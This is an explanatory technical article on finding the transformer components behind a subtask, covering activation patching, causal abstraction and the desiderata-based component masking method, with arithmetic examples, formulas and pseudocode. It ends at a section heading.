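# Finding the Components of a Transformer That Perform a Subtask by Specifying Their Causal Properties

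## Model components, counterfactual prompts and activation patching

Desiderata-based component masking (DCM) is a method for finding which parts of a trained language model carry out a particular step of a task. The researcher specifies in advance how the model's output should change, or stay the same, when those parts receive internal values computed on a different prompt. An optimiser then searches for parts that meet this specification. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tried it on short arithmetic problems. DCM is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs and where in the network they happen. It extends an older experiment called activation patching, and both depend on how information travels through a transformer, the type of neural network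 behind most current language models.

### How information reaches the last token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These raw scores are the logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. In a decoder-only transformer, the variety to which the GPT models belong, every token of the prompt starts as a vector, and a stack of layers then adjusts that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this evolving vector the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the initial token vector and everything that earlier layers have contributed.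 Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of the attention layer and $m$ that of the MLP block.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and heads move information between tokens. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the streams at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream at $i$:

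$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that the output of an attention layer equals the sum of its heads' outputs, which justifies treating each head as a separate component. Unlike a head, an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions.

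The model makes its prediction by decoding only the final token's stream into logits after the last layer. In the prompt "x=6, y=2, x+y=", the final token is the equals sign. MLP blocks work within a single position, so the answer can depend on the 6 only if one attention head, or several in sequence, carries information about it to the equals sign. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state in *The Hydra Effect* that a component at an earlier position can influence the output only through at least one attention head. Davies and colleagues therefore restricted their search to what each component adds to the final token's stream. In LLaMA-13B, the 40-layer model they studied, that left 1,640 candidates, including both heads and MLP blocks.

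### A behaviour, its subtasks and its circuit

Answering "x=6, y=2, x+y=" with 8 is a behaviour, which an observer can check. A person doing the sum would look up x, look up y, notice the plus sign and add. Each of these steps is a subtask. A network may not divide the work in the same way, and might instead use a shortcut from particular pairs of digits to answers. Davies and colleagues therefore hypothesise that certain components copy the value of x into the final token's stream, and that the model then combines it with the value of y.

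A circuit is the part of the network responsible for a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge between two components when one takes as input what the other added to the residual stream. They define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task.

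A circuit for two-variable addition would contain the components for every subtask, with nothing to indicate which ones fetch x and which ones add. Some of those components may also belong to other circuits, since a model also has to fetch x to subtract. Davies and colleagues looked for these shared components, whereas most earlier work looked for the full circuit from input to output.

### Replacing one activation

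An activation is the value that a component computes on a given prompt. Activation patching replaces one activation with the value that the same component computed on another prompt, and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation. In the following experiment, the original prompt is "x=6, y=2, x+y=", with the answer 8, and the alternate prompt is "x=3, y=2, x+y=", with the answer 5.

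1. Run the model on the alternate prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record its logits for 8 and 5.
3. Run the original prompt a second time, but at one chosen component, say a single head at the final token, discard the activation and insert the stored one.
4. Let the rest of the forward pass proceed, so that every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream.
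5. Compare the new logits with those from step 2.

A researcher usually repeats steps 3 to 5 for every component of interest and ranks the components by effect.

The comparison in step 5 needs a metric, and the most common is the logit difference: the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, here 8 minus 5. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs. With the alternate prompt's activation going into the original run, that gives

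$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{original}}}{LD_{\text{alternate}} - LD_{\text{original}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it moved the output all the way to the alternate prompt's. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the original prompt, −4 on the alternate prompt and +1 after patching. The effect is then (1 − 4)/(−4 − 4), or 0.375.

Accuracy would not have changed in this case, because the logit for 8 is still higher than the logit for 5. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference for exploratory work because many components usually contribute to an answer but few decide it alone, so a metric that changes only when the top answer does will miss most of them. Probabilities can also mislead, since a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Logit difference also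 cancels out the effect of any component that favours all digits equally. However, a fall from +4 to +1, as in the invented figures above, could mean either that the patch promoted 5 or that it damaged the model and made all its predictions less certain. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately to find out which happened.

Because step 4 lets everything downstream recompute, the score measures a total effect. McGrath and colleagues define it as

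$$TE(z \to z', Y, u) = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

where $u$ is the prompt, $Z$ the component, $z$ its ordinary activation, $z'$ the replacement and $Y$ the output measure. The operator $do$ marks a value that the experimenter sets by hand. A direct effect, by contrast, holds every other component at its unpatched value, so that only the component's own addition to the final stream counts. The difference matters a good deal for subtasks. A head that fetches x for a later block to add may do almost nothing to the logits directly, and its importance shows up only when the later block is free to respond.

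The total effect also includes responses unrelated to the original computation. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers changed their outputs, which restored roughly 70% of the lost logit around the middle of the network. A small score is therefore weak evidence that a component did little in the intact model. Path patching, which limits a replacement's effect to a chosen path, can separate some of these contributions.

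### Where the experiment came from

The underlying idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which predates language models and measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts partly by itself and partly through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", which were about 3.1% and 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", they were 31.5% and 2.4%. They then kept the nurse prompt but set a single component to the value it would have had under "man", to measure how much of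 the shift that component transmitted. In a related experiment on pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

Causal effects are much easier to measure in a network than in a patient. We can run a model on the same sentence under any number of interventions, but we cannot observe the same person both taking and not taking a drug.

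Meng and colleagues turned this into a method for locating facts, called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. Averaged across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

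Both of these papers call the effect of editing the prompt the "total effect" and the part of it that passes through one component an "indirect effect". McGrath and colleagues run the same experiment but treat the component itself as the cause, so the measured effect is a total effect in their terms.

Researchers have since moved away from noise, and DCM uses real prompts throughout. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in real words, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In that model, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and on ordinary prompts they give it an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, the weight split almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Swapping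 words to form another valid sentence left the attention pattern intact. The choice of method also changed the conclusions about factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where noise produced a peak two to five times as high as word swaps did. Zhang and Nanda do not go so far as to call the noise results illusory, but they recommend swaps wherever a suitable counterfactual prompt exists.

### Direction of patching, ablation and faithfulness

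If a model shows a behaviour on one prompt (the clean prompt) but not on another (the corrupted prompt), a researcher can patch in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

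Suppose a model does fetch x, fetch y and add them, and the corrupted prompt changes both values, to x=3 and y=4. Corrupting the x-fetching head alone in the clean run ruins the answer 8. Restoring that head alone in the corrupted run does not bring 8 back, because y is still 4, so an ideal adder would answer 10. When a step needs both inputs, as addition does, noising finds components that denoising misses. The reverse holds when two heads carry the same value and either is enough, because corrupting one changes nothing while restoring one brings back the answer. The adder example shows that a restoring patch can fail even when the restored head holds the right value. *PatchLens* (2026) overlooks this possibility in its simpler reading for non-experts, which takes an unchanged output after a restoring patch to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

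Neither prompt in the earlier pair is corrupted, since they differ only in x. Patching the alternate activation into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer 8. If the answer becomes 5, the patch also shows that the component is sufficient to pass on everything that distinguishes the two prompts.

Ablation is less precise than patching. It overwrites an activation with zeros, or with the component's average over a dataset, to remove whatever the component contributed. But an activation holds many pieces of information at once. On "The Colosseum is in", it may encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation will hurt the model's performance if the model was using any of these, whereas patching in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the landmark.

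Ablation is still useful for checking a whole circuit. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. This share depends heavily on which connections count as outside. Makou and colleagues scored circuits for a copying task in two ways. The first kept only the connections that the discovery algorithm had selected. The second kept every outgoing connection of the components where those connections start, which raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

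### What a patching score leaves open

A patching score depends on the pair of prompts used. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that respond to the change of person but misses any that respond only to the fact that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. Using the John and Mary sentences, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they changed the second "John", but almost always found all three when they changed the two names in the opening clause.

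The arithmetic pair has a similar problem. Changing x from 6 to 3 changes the value the model has to fetch, but it also changes the sum and the digit the model outputs. A head in the middle of the network that copies x to the equals sign should get a high score, and so should an MLP block near the end that receives the sum and raises the logit of the right digit. Patching either one can turn the 8 into a 5, and the logit difference may be the same for both, so the scores may not show which component carries the value of x and which carries the sum.

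## What a causal desideratum specifies

Changing the operator, unlike changing x, distinguishes the component that fetches x from the one that receives the sum. On the alternate prompt "x=6, y=2, x-y=", a head that copies x still carries a 6, so patching it should leave the original answer at 8. A late MLP block that receives the finished answer carries a 4, so patching it should change the 8 to a 4. Davies and colleagues build their method from such contrasts, specifying each as a patching experiment and the result expected if the patch covers the right components.

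### Triples and their targets

Each experiment is a triple $(o, a, t)$ of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target. Write $M_{C \leftarrow a}(o)$ for the output of the model $M$ on prompt $o$ when the components in the set $C$, and only those, receive the activations they have on prompt $a$. The set $C$ meets the triple if

$$M_{C \leftarrow a}(o) = t$$

A desideratum is a set of triples that test the same causal property, typically with many different numbers filled into one template.

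If the target is the alternate prompt's answer, the triple tests for dependence, meaning that the output should change with what the sought components carry. This works only if the two prompts differ in nothing else that affects the answer. If the target is the original prompt's answer, the triple tests for invariance, and the prompts should differ in something that doesn't affect what the sought components carry. The target can also be an answer to neither prompt, obtained by combining one piece of the alternate prompt with the rest of the original.

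Dependence and invariance are of little use separately. Patching every component reproduces the run on the alternate prompt, so the whole model satisfies any dependence triple. Patching nothing satisfies any invariance triple, provided the model can do the original sum. For arithmetic, Davies and colleagues used one desideratum of each kind, value dependence and operation invariance. Without operation invariance, the search selected late MLP blocks instead of mid-network heads. Their definition also allows third-value targets, but their arithmetic experiment has none.

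### Four candidates for one job

Suppose a model answers "x=6, y=2, x+y=" using four components at the final token. V carries the value of x, Y carries the value of y, O carries the operator, and S carries the answer, which the model computes from the other three. Real components are seldom this specialized, but the simplification lets us work out every patched answer by hand. The column headings below give three alternate prompts and their targets, and the cells give the model's answer to the original prompt after the patch.

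| Patched | Value dependence: x=9, y=2, x+y (target 11) | Operation invariance: x=6, y=2, x−y (target 8) | Third value: x=9, y=3, x−y (target 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| V | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| O | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| S | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| V and Y | 11 | 8 | 12 |

On the value dependence triple, patching either V or S produces the target, 11. V makes the model add 9 and 2, while S inserts the 11 directly. Patching Y or O fails because y and the operator are the same in both prompts. On the operation invariance triple, V and Y hold the same numbers in both prompts, so patching either one leaves the answer at the target, 8. Patching O makes the model subtract, and patching S inserts the alternate prompt's answer, 4. V is the only single component that produces both targets.

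Replacing the activations of both V and Y also produces the target outputs. Since y is 2 in every prompt of the first two triples, replacing Y's activation has no effect. These triples don't rule out Y, so only a preference for small sets would exclude it. DCM penalizes larger sets, but this penalty discards any component whose activation never differs between the paired prompts, whether or not it belongs to the mechanism.

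A third-value triple provides evidence for excluding Y. Its alternate prompt, "x=9, y=3, x-y=", has the answer 6. If only the value of x is patched in, the model should still add the original y, which gives 9 + 2 = 11. Patching V and Y together gives 12. This triple is stricter than the other two combined, because V alone is the only one of the sixteen possible subsets of the four components that produces 11. An invariance triple would also exclude Y if its alternate prompt changed y along with the operator. For example, with the alternate prompt "x=6, y=3, x-y=" and the target 8, patching V and Y gives 9.

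Davies and colleagues counted an answer as right if its first digit was right, so their test doesn't distinguish 11 from 12. Using two-digit values for x and y can avoid this problem. With the original x=61, y=22 and the alternate x=74, y=13, V alone leads to 96 and the pair to 87, which have different first digits.

A component might also carry something that merely coincides with the value of x. In every prompt in the table, x is the larger of the two numbers. If the model stored the larger number in one component and the smaller in another, the "larger number" component would meet all three targets. The alternate prompt "x=1, y=5, x+y=" would reveal this, because the target is then 1 + 2 = 3, whereas bringing in the larger number gives 5 + 2 = 7. If a researcher avoids negative answers by only subtracting a smaller y from a larger x, the dataset could easily have too few prompts of this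 type.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed the prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to avoid a similar coincidence. One task is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and they hypothesise that the model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. For example, the right option might be the fourth of A, B, C and D on the original prompt, and the second of J, K, L and M on the alternate. Patching a component that carries the position from the alternate prompt into the original should make the model answer B, the second letter on the original prompt, while patching one that carries the letter should make it answer K. If the alternate prompt had also used the letters A to D, both patches would lead to B, and no amount of such data would distinguish the two components.

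### Targets as the predictions of a causal model

The answer 11 appears in neither prompt of the third-value triple. To arrive at it, we needed a small theory of how the model works: it fetches x, and then applies the operator to the fetched value and y. Research on causal abstraction gives such theories a standard form. A causal model, in this literature, is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. For the running example, the rules are

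$$V = x, \qquad A = V \circ y$$

where $\circ$ is plus or minus and $A$ is the answer. A neural network is also a causal model under this definition, with activations as its variables, which makes it possible to run the same experiment on the theory and on the network.

That experiment is the interchange intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define $\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, Z)$ as the output of the model $\mathcal{M}$ on a "base" input $b$ when the variables $Z$ take the values they would have on a "source" input $s$. Base and source are the original and alternate prompts under other names. On a network, the operation is ordinary activation patching. What causal abstraction adds is the matching intervention on the theory, which computes the result to expect. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model above, every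 target in the table comes from one formula:

$$t = \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, o, a, V)$$

With the source "x=9, y=2, x+y=", the formula gives 9 + 2 = 11. With "x=6, y=2, x-y=" it gives 6 + 2 = 8, and with "x=9, y=3, x-y=" it gives 11 again. Dependence, invariance and third values therefore all result from the same intervention on the same variable, and which one we get depends on what differs between the prompts.

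*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example, which also concerns addition. In it, a network sums three numbers, and the theory is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to this partial sum. The answer is 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). If some location in the network holds the partial sum, replacing its value on the base with its value on the source should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which differs from both answers. The paper's procedure is to write down a causal model, search for an alignment between its variables and locations in the network, and test the alignment with interchange interventions.

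In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), an alignment assigns each variable of the causal model its own set of network parts and leaves the remaining parts unassigned. The mask that DCM learns is an alignment for a single variable, so *Causal Abstraction* lists the work of Davies and colleagues among methods that learn a binary mask to select the features for a high-level variable. Mueller and colleagues use masking the same way, with a causal model as the source of supervision. Davies and colleagues state their hypothesis in words and do not write out the causal model behind it.

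A list of desiderata only partly specifies a causal model, so different causal models can fit the same list, as happened with the "larger number" component. A causal model is an abstraction of a network only if the two agree on every pair of inputs. With single-digit values and two operators, there are 200 possible prompts and so 40,000 ordered pairs, and a desideratum samples a few of them. Value dependence and operation invariance concern one variable and don't specify whether separate components carry y and the operator. Each triple also has only one alternate prompt, whereas the general definition of an interchange intervention allows several sources, so x's value could come from one prompt and y's from another.

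*Inducing Causal Structure*, by Geiger and colleagues, uses these targets to train the network itself. It takes the causal model's output as the correct label and trains the network's weights until the patched output matches. This gives the network a structure that it may not have had before. DCM tries to find a structure that is already there, so it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only which components to patch.

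### Interchange intervention accuracy

Agreement on every pair is too much to ask of a real network, so researchers report the share of pairs on which the theory and the network agree. This is interchange intervention accuracy. For a set of prompt pairs $P$, a network $\mathcal{N}$ and a set of components $C$ aligned with the variable $V$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(o,a) \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, o, a, C) = \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, o, a, V)\big]$$

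where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. For a list of desiderata whose targets come from $\mathcal{H}$, it is simply the share of triples on which the patched model hits the target.

*Inducing Causal Structure* contains a toy network that shows why ordinary accuracy is no substitute. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs $p$ and $q$, coded as 0 or 1, and gets all four cases right. According to the causal model, one hidden unit carries $p$ and the other carries $q$. Each unit actually picks up a little of the other input as well:

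$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, which exceeds the threshold only because of the small leaks. If we replace $h_1$ in the base $p=0, q=1$ with its value from the source $p=1, q=0$, the causal model outputs "true", since both of its variables are now true. But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible interchange interventions fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%, even though the network's output is correct on all ordinary inputs.

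The measure depends a good deal on which pairs are averaged. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not prescribe them. If the original and the alternate are the same prompt in every pair, interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy.

A less obvious case comes up in two-digit addition, where Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that language models carry the one. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so moving the carry variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. If a researcher drew pairs of sums at random, about half the pairs would agree on whether to carry, because 45 of the 100 combinations of final digits produce a carry. For those pairs the target is the original answer, so a component that had nothing to do with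 carrying would score about 50%. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out the crucial cases, and they fixed their pairs in advance for each task. On the addition pairs, the best mask over the dimensions of a hidden vector in Llama-3.1 8B scored 58% for the carry variable. In the same model, the best mask for the answer letter scored 100% on easy school science questions. These figures make the carry hypothesis look doubtful, at least for the places in the network where they searched.

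Averaging can also hide an imbalance between dependence and invariance. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark on the attributes of entities (such as a city's country and language), scores the two separately before combining them. Its Cause score measures whether an intervention on a feature changes the attribute that the feature should encode, and its Isolation score measures whether the other attributes stay the same. *RAVEL* notes that a perfect score on both may be unattainable, because a network may store two attributes in a form that no method can separate. If the network stored the value of x and the operator this way, no mask could fully satisfy both value dependence and operation invariance, and the failure would be evidence of how the network stores them.

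However, a low score alone does not refute the causal model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. If patching ten components fails to produce most of the target outputs, the set might be missing an eleventh, the value might be encoded along a direction that spans several components, or the model might never fetch x as a separate step.

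### What the researcher has to know beforehand

To write the two arithmetic desiderata, Davies and colleagues had to assume that LLaMA-13B fetches x in a distinct step, and that the same components do this for both addition and subtraction. They also had to decide where the value would arrive (the final token) and how finely to divide the model. A third-value target also requires an assumption about the later steps. We could set the target to 11 only because we assumed that the model would apply the original operator to the new x and the old y. For dependence and invariance, the answers to the two prompts are enough to set the target.

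The model must also be able to do the task. Missing a target of 11 after patching is not evidence against V if the model gets 9 + 2 wrong without any patching. Mueller and colleagues therefore removed every example in which the model failed on the original prompt or any of its alternates. This keeps the model's arithmetic errors from being mistaken for errors of interpretation, but it restricts the explanation to cases in which the model succeeds.

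Davies and colleagues call their approach automated and say that it requires only the desiderata. Their project page divides the work into four steps: choose the size of the components, define the desiderata, generate a matching dataset and learn the mask. "Automated" describes the last step well, since nobody could try all combinations of 1,640 components by hand, and the optimiser works without guidance on which to try. But the second step is hardly automated, because the researcher has to come up with both the hypothesis and the rival hypotheses that the triples should exclude.

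According to the same page, a major advantage of desiderata is that they reveal what the components are doing as well as where they are. This is partly true, since a set of heads that meets many varied triples does behave as carriers of x's value would. But the researcher supplies the description "carries the value of x", and the search can only confirm or fail to confirm it. If x were always the larger number in the prompts, the search would also confirm that description for the "larger number" component.

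Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, make a similar criticism of causal abstraction in general. They call the usual workflow evaluative rather than constructive, because it can show that a hypothesis is imperfect without showing how to improve it. They propose looking at which pairs of inputs fail. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is a true-or-false comparison of two tokens, and deliberately started from a causal model with a single variable, the final answer. At one intermediate location, this variable had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. This is weak evidence that the location carries the final answer, because a location that carried only $o_3$ would score about 0.81 by chance agreement, given that each comparison is true half of the time.

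They then grouped the inputs so that swaps within a group nearly always worked. $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true in one group and false in the other, where the answer therefore depended on $o_3$ alone. This boundary suggested that $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was a variable missing from the causal model. Repeating the procedure on the new variable also revealed $o_1$, and with it the rest of the formula. This automates part of what DCM leaves to the researcher. However, one of the two classifiers that characterised the boundary used hand-labelled truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, which were the terms needed to state the missing variable.

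## How a learned mask searches for the components

With the desiderata fixed, the remaining task is to find a set of components that meets them. Checking one set is cheap, since it takes a single patched run per triple, but there are far too many sets to check. LLaMA-13B offered 1,640 candidates, and even a researcher who somehow knew that exactly ten of them did the job would face

$$\binom{1640}{10} \approx 4 \times 10^{25}$$

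possible choices. At a million sets per second, trying them all would take more than a trillion years. If the size of the set is unknown, the number of choices is $2^{1640}$, which has 494 digits. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, prove that for a fixed set size $S$ the number of sets grows as $N^S$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Splitting every component in two for a finer search would therefore multiply the figure for ten components by about a thousand.

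Patching the components one at a time needs only 1,640 runs per prompt pair, but it misses components that matter only in combination. Two redundant heads that both copy the value of x, for example, each score zero, although patching both would turn the answer 8 into 11. Yan and colleagues looked for such interactions among 36 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They patched the heads in pairs and subtracted the two single effects from the joint effect:

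$$I_{ij} = E(\{i,j\}) - E(\{i\}) - E(\{j\})$$

If effects added up, every $I_{ij}$ would be zero. On sentences that test for gender stereotypes, $I_{ij}$ was positive for some pairs and negative for others.

### Weights in place of yes-or-no choices

DCM avoids the enumeration by letting a component be partly patched. Each component $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the list of all the weights is the mask. At $w_i = 1$ the component keeps its own activation, and at $w_i = 0$ it takes the one from the alternate prompt. In between, it passes on a blend:

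$$\bar v_i = w_i \, v_i + (1 - w_i)\, v_{a,i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation that the component computes during the patched run, and $v_{a,i}$ is the stored activation from the alternate prompt. If a head's activation were a single number, with value 6 on the original prompt and 9 on the alternate, a weight of 0.75 would give 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.75. Real activations are vectors, and the same weight applies to every entry.

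The model may never produce such a blend on any real prompt. Its use is that the output now changes smoothly with the weights, so the optimiser can ask which way to nudge each one. The answer is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar v_i} \cdot (v_i - v_{a,i})$$

The first factor in the formula measures how sensitive the loss is to what the component passes on, and the second is the difference between the component's two activations. One backward pass through the network yields all 1,640 slopes, whereas nudging the weights one by one would take 1,640 extra runs. If a component's activation is the same on both prompts, its slope is zero, so only the sparsity penalty acts on it and the component drops out.

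The stored activations $v_{a,i}$ come from an ordinary run on the alternate prompt. The activations $v_i$ come from a run on the original prompt in which, as Davies and colleagues point out, patching earlier layers changes a later component's $v_i$ before the blend. For example, if the mask patches V, the component that carries x, but not S, the component that carries the answer, S ends up with 11 instead of 8.

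Each evaluation of the loss applies the whole mask at once, so it tests the components together. Two redundant heads can both be selected, because the gradient for one depends on how far the other is already patched.

### The loss and the algorithm

Write $M_w(o,a)$ for the model's output on the original prompt $o$ when the mask $w$ blends in activations from the alternate prompt $a$. Each triple contributes a mismatch $\ell$ between this output and the target $t$. DCM averages the mismatch within a desideratum, adds up the desiderata, and adds a sparsity penalty:

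$$\mathcal{L}_d(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(o,a,t)\in d} \ell\big(M_w(o,a),\,t\big)$$

$$J(w) = \sum_{d \in D} \mathcal{L}_d(w) + \lambda \sum_i (1-w_i)^{1/2}$$

Because of the averaging, a desideratum with ten triples counts as much as one with a hundred.

Davies and colleagues measured the mismatch with the logit difference, which is the alternate answer's logit minus the original's. They maximised it on value dependence triples and minimised it on operation invariance triples. Accuracy can't be used as the measure because it stays flat until the top answer changes, so it has no useful slope.

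In pseudocode, the search runs as follows.

```
inputs: frozen model M, components 1..N, desiderata D, strength λ
give every weight w[i] a starting value

repeat until the loss stops falling:
    J = λ * sum over i of (1 - w[i])^0.5
    for each desideratum d in D:
        for each triple (o, a, t) in d:
            run M on a and store every activation va[i]
            run M on o; for each component i, in layer order:
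                compute v[i] from the already altered stream
                pass on w[i] * v[i] + (1 - w[i]) * va[i]
            J = J + mismatch(output, t) / (number of triples in d)
    take a gradient step on w, leaving the model's parameters alone
    clamp every w[i] to the range 0 to 1

round every w[i] to 0 or 1
return the components with w[i] = 0
```

After each step, clamping resets any weight above 1 to 1 and any weight below 0 to 0. In practice, each step would use a batch of triples. Davies and colleagues saved memory by alternating between steps on the two desiderata instead of summing them first.

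### Why the penalty takes a square root

Without a penalty, nothing would discourage the optimiser from patching components that contribute next to nothing. The penalty should count the patched components, but a count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a component is patched at all, and a jump has no slope. A common substitute adds up the patched shares $p_i = 1 - w_i$, each raised to some power $q$. The exponent gives the penalty its name, so $q = 1$ is the ℓ1 penalty and $q = 0.5$ the ℓ0.5 penalty that DCM uses. All three masks below do the same total amount of patching, but their costs differ:

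| Mask | ℓ0 (a count) | ℓ0.5 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one component fully patched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two components half-patched | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| four components quarter-patched | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A penalty on the squares of the mask weights is smallest when the patch is spread thinly over many components, but the search is for a few. An ℓ1 penalty is the same for all three masks. A square-root penalty is smallest for the concentrated mask, as a count of the nonzero weights would be, and unlike a count it has a slope that training can follow.

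That slope is $\lambda / (2\sqrt{p})$. At $p = 1$ it is half of λ, at $p = 0.25$ it equals λ, and at $p = 0.01$ it is five times λ. The penalty therefore pushes barely patched components out of the set much more strongly than fully patched ones. An ℓ1 penalty has the same slope everywhere, so it pushes just as hard on the components that the search should keep. The square root's slope is infinite at $p = 0$, which makes an entirely unpatched model a poor place to start. In a similar search, Yan and colleagues start every weight at 0.5.

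The formula for $J$ applies the penalty to $1 - w$. Davies and colleagues describe it in words, as a penalty over the mask entries that encourages patching only a few components. Since $w = 1$ means unpatched in their notation, a penalty on $w$ itself would do the reverse: it would charge nothing for patching the whole model and 1,630 for patching ten components. Three of the same researchers later wrote the term out in Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, where the loss is

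$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - w_i)$$

with λ at 0.01. This version does act on $1 - w$, but the square root is gone, so it no longer favours one fully patched head over two half-patched ones. DCM is better thought of as a family of objectives than as a single fixed formula.

### How strong to make it

The strength λ is the penalty added to the loss for each fully patched component, so patching a component is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than λ. Suppose that patching a first head lowers the loss by 1.2, a second by a further 0.5, a third by 0.04 and a fourth by 0.01. The search should then select the first three heads at λ = 0.03 but only the first two at λ = 0.1. Because λ doesn't directly set the number of components, a researcher who wants exactly five has to rerun the search with different strengths until it returns a set of about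 that size.

Davies and colleagues did this and plotted accuracy on fresh prompts against the number of patched components. About ten was the smallest number that scored well on both desiderata. Smaller sets scored badly on value dependence, which the researchers took to mean that the mask was missing some of the heads that copy the value. Ten is therefore where they judged the trade-off between accuracy and number of components to be best. A mechanism with many weak contributors would have no natural cut-off.

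A value of λ also does not carry over from one mismatch measure to another. A penalty of 0.03 is small relative to a logit difference of several units, but it would be substantial if the loss were a probability, which can never improve by more than 1. Yan and colleagues similarly say that raw metrics vary so much in scale that it is hard to choose a consistent penalty strength.

### What rounding can break

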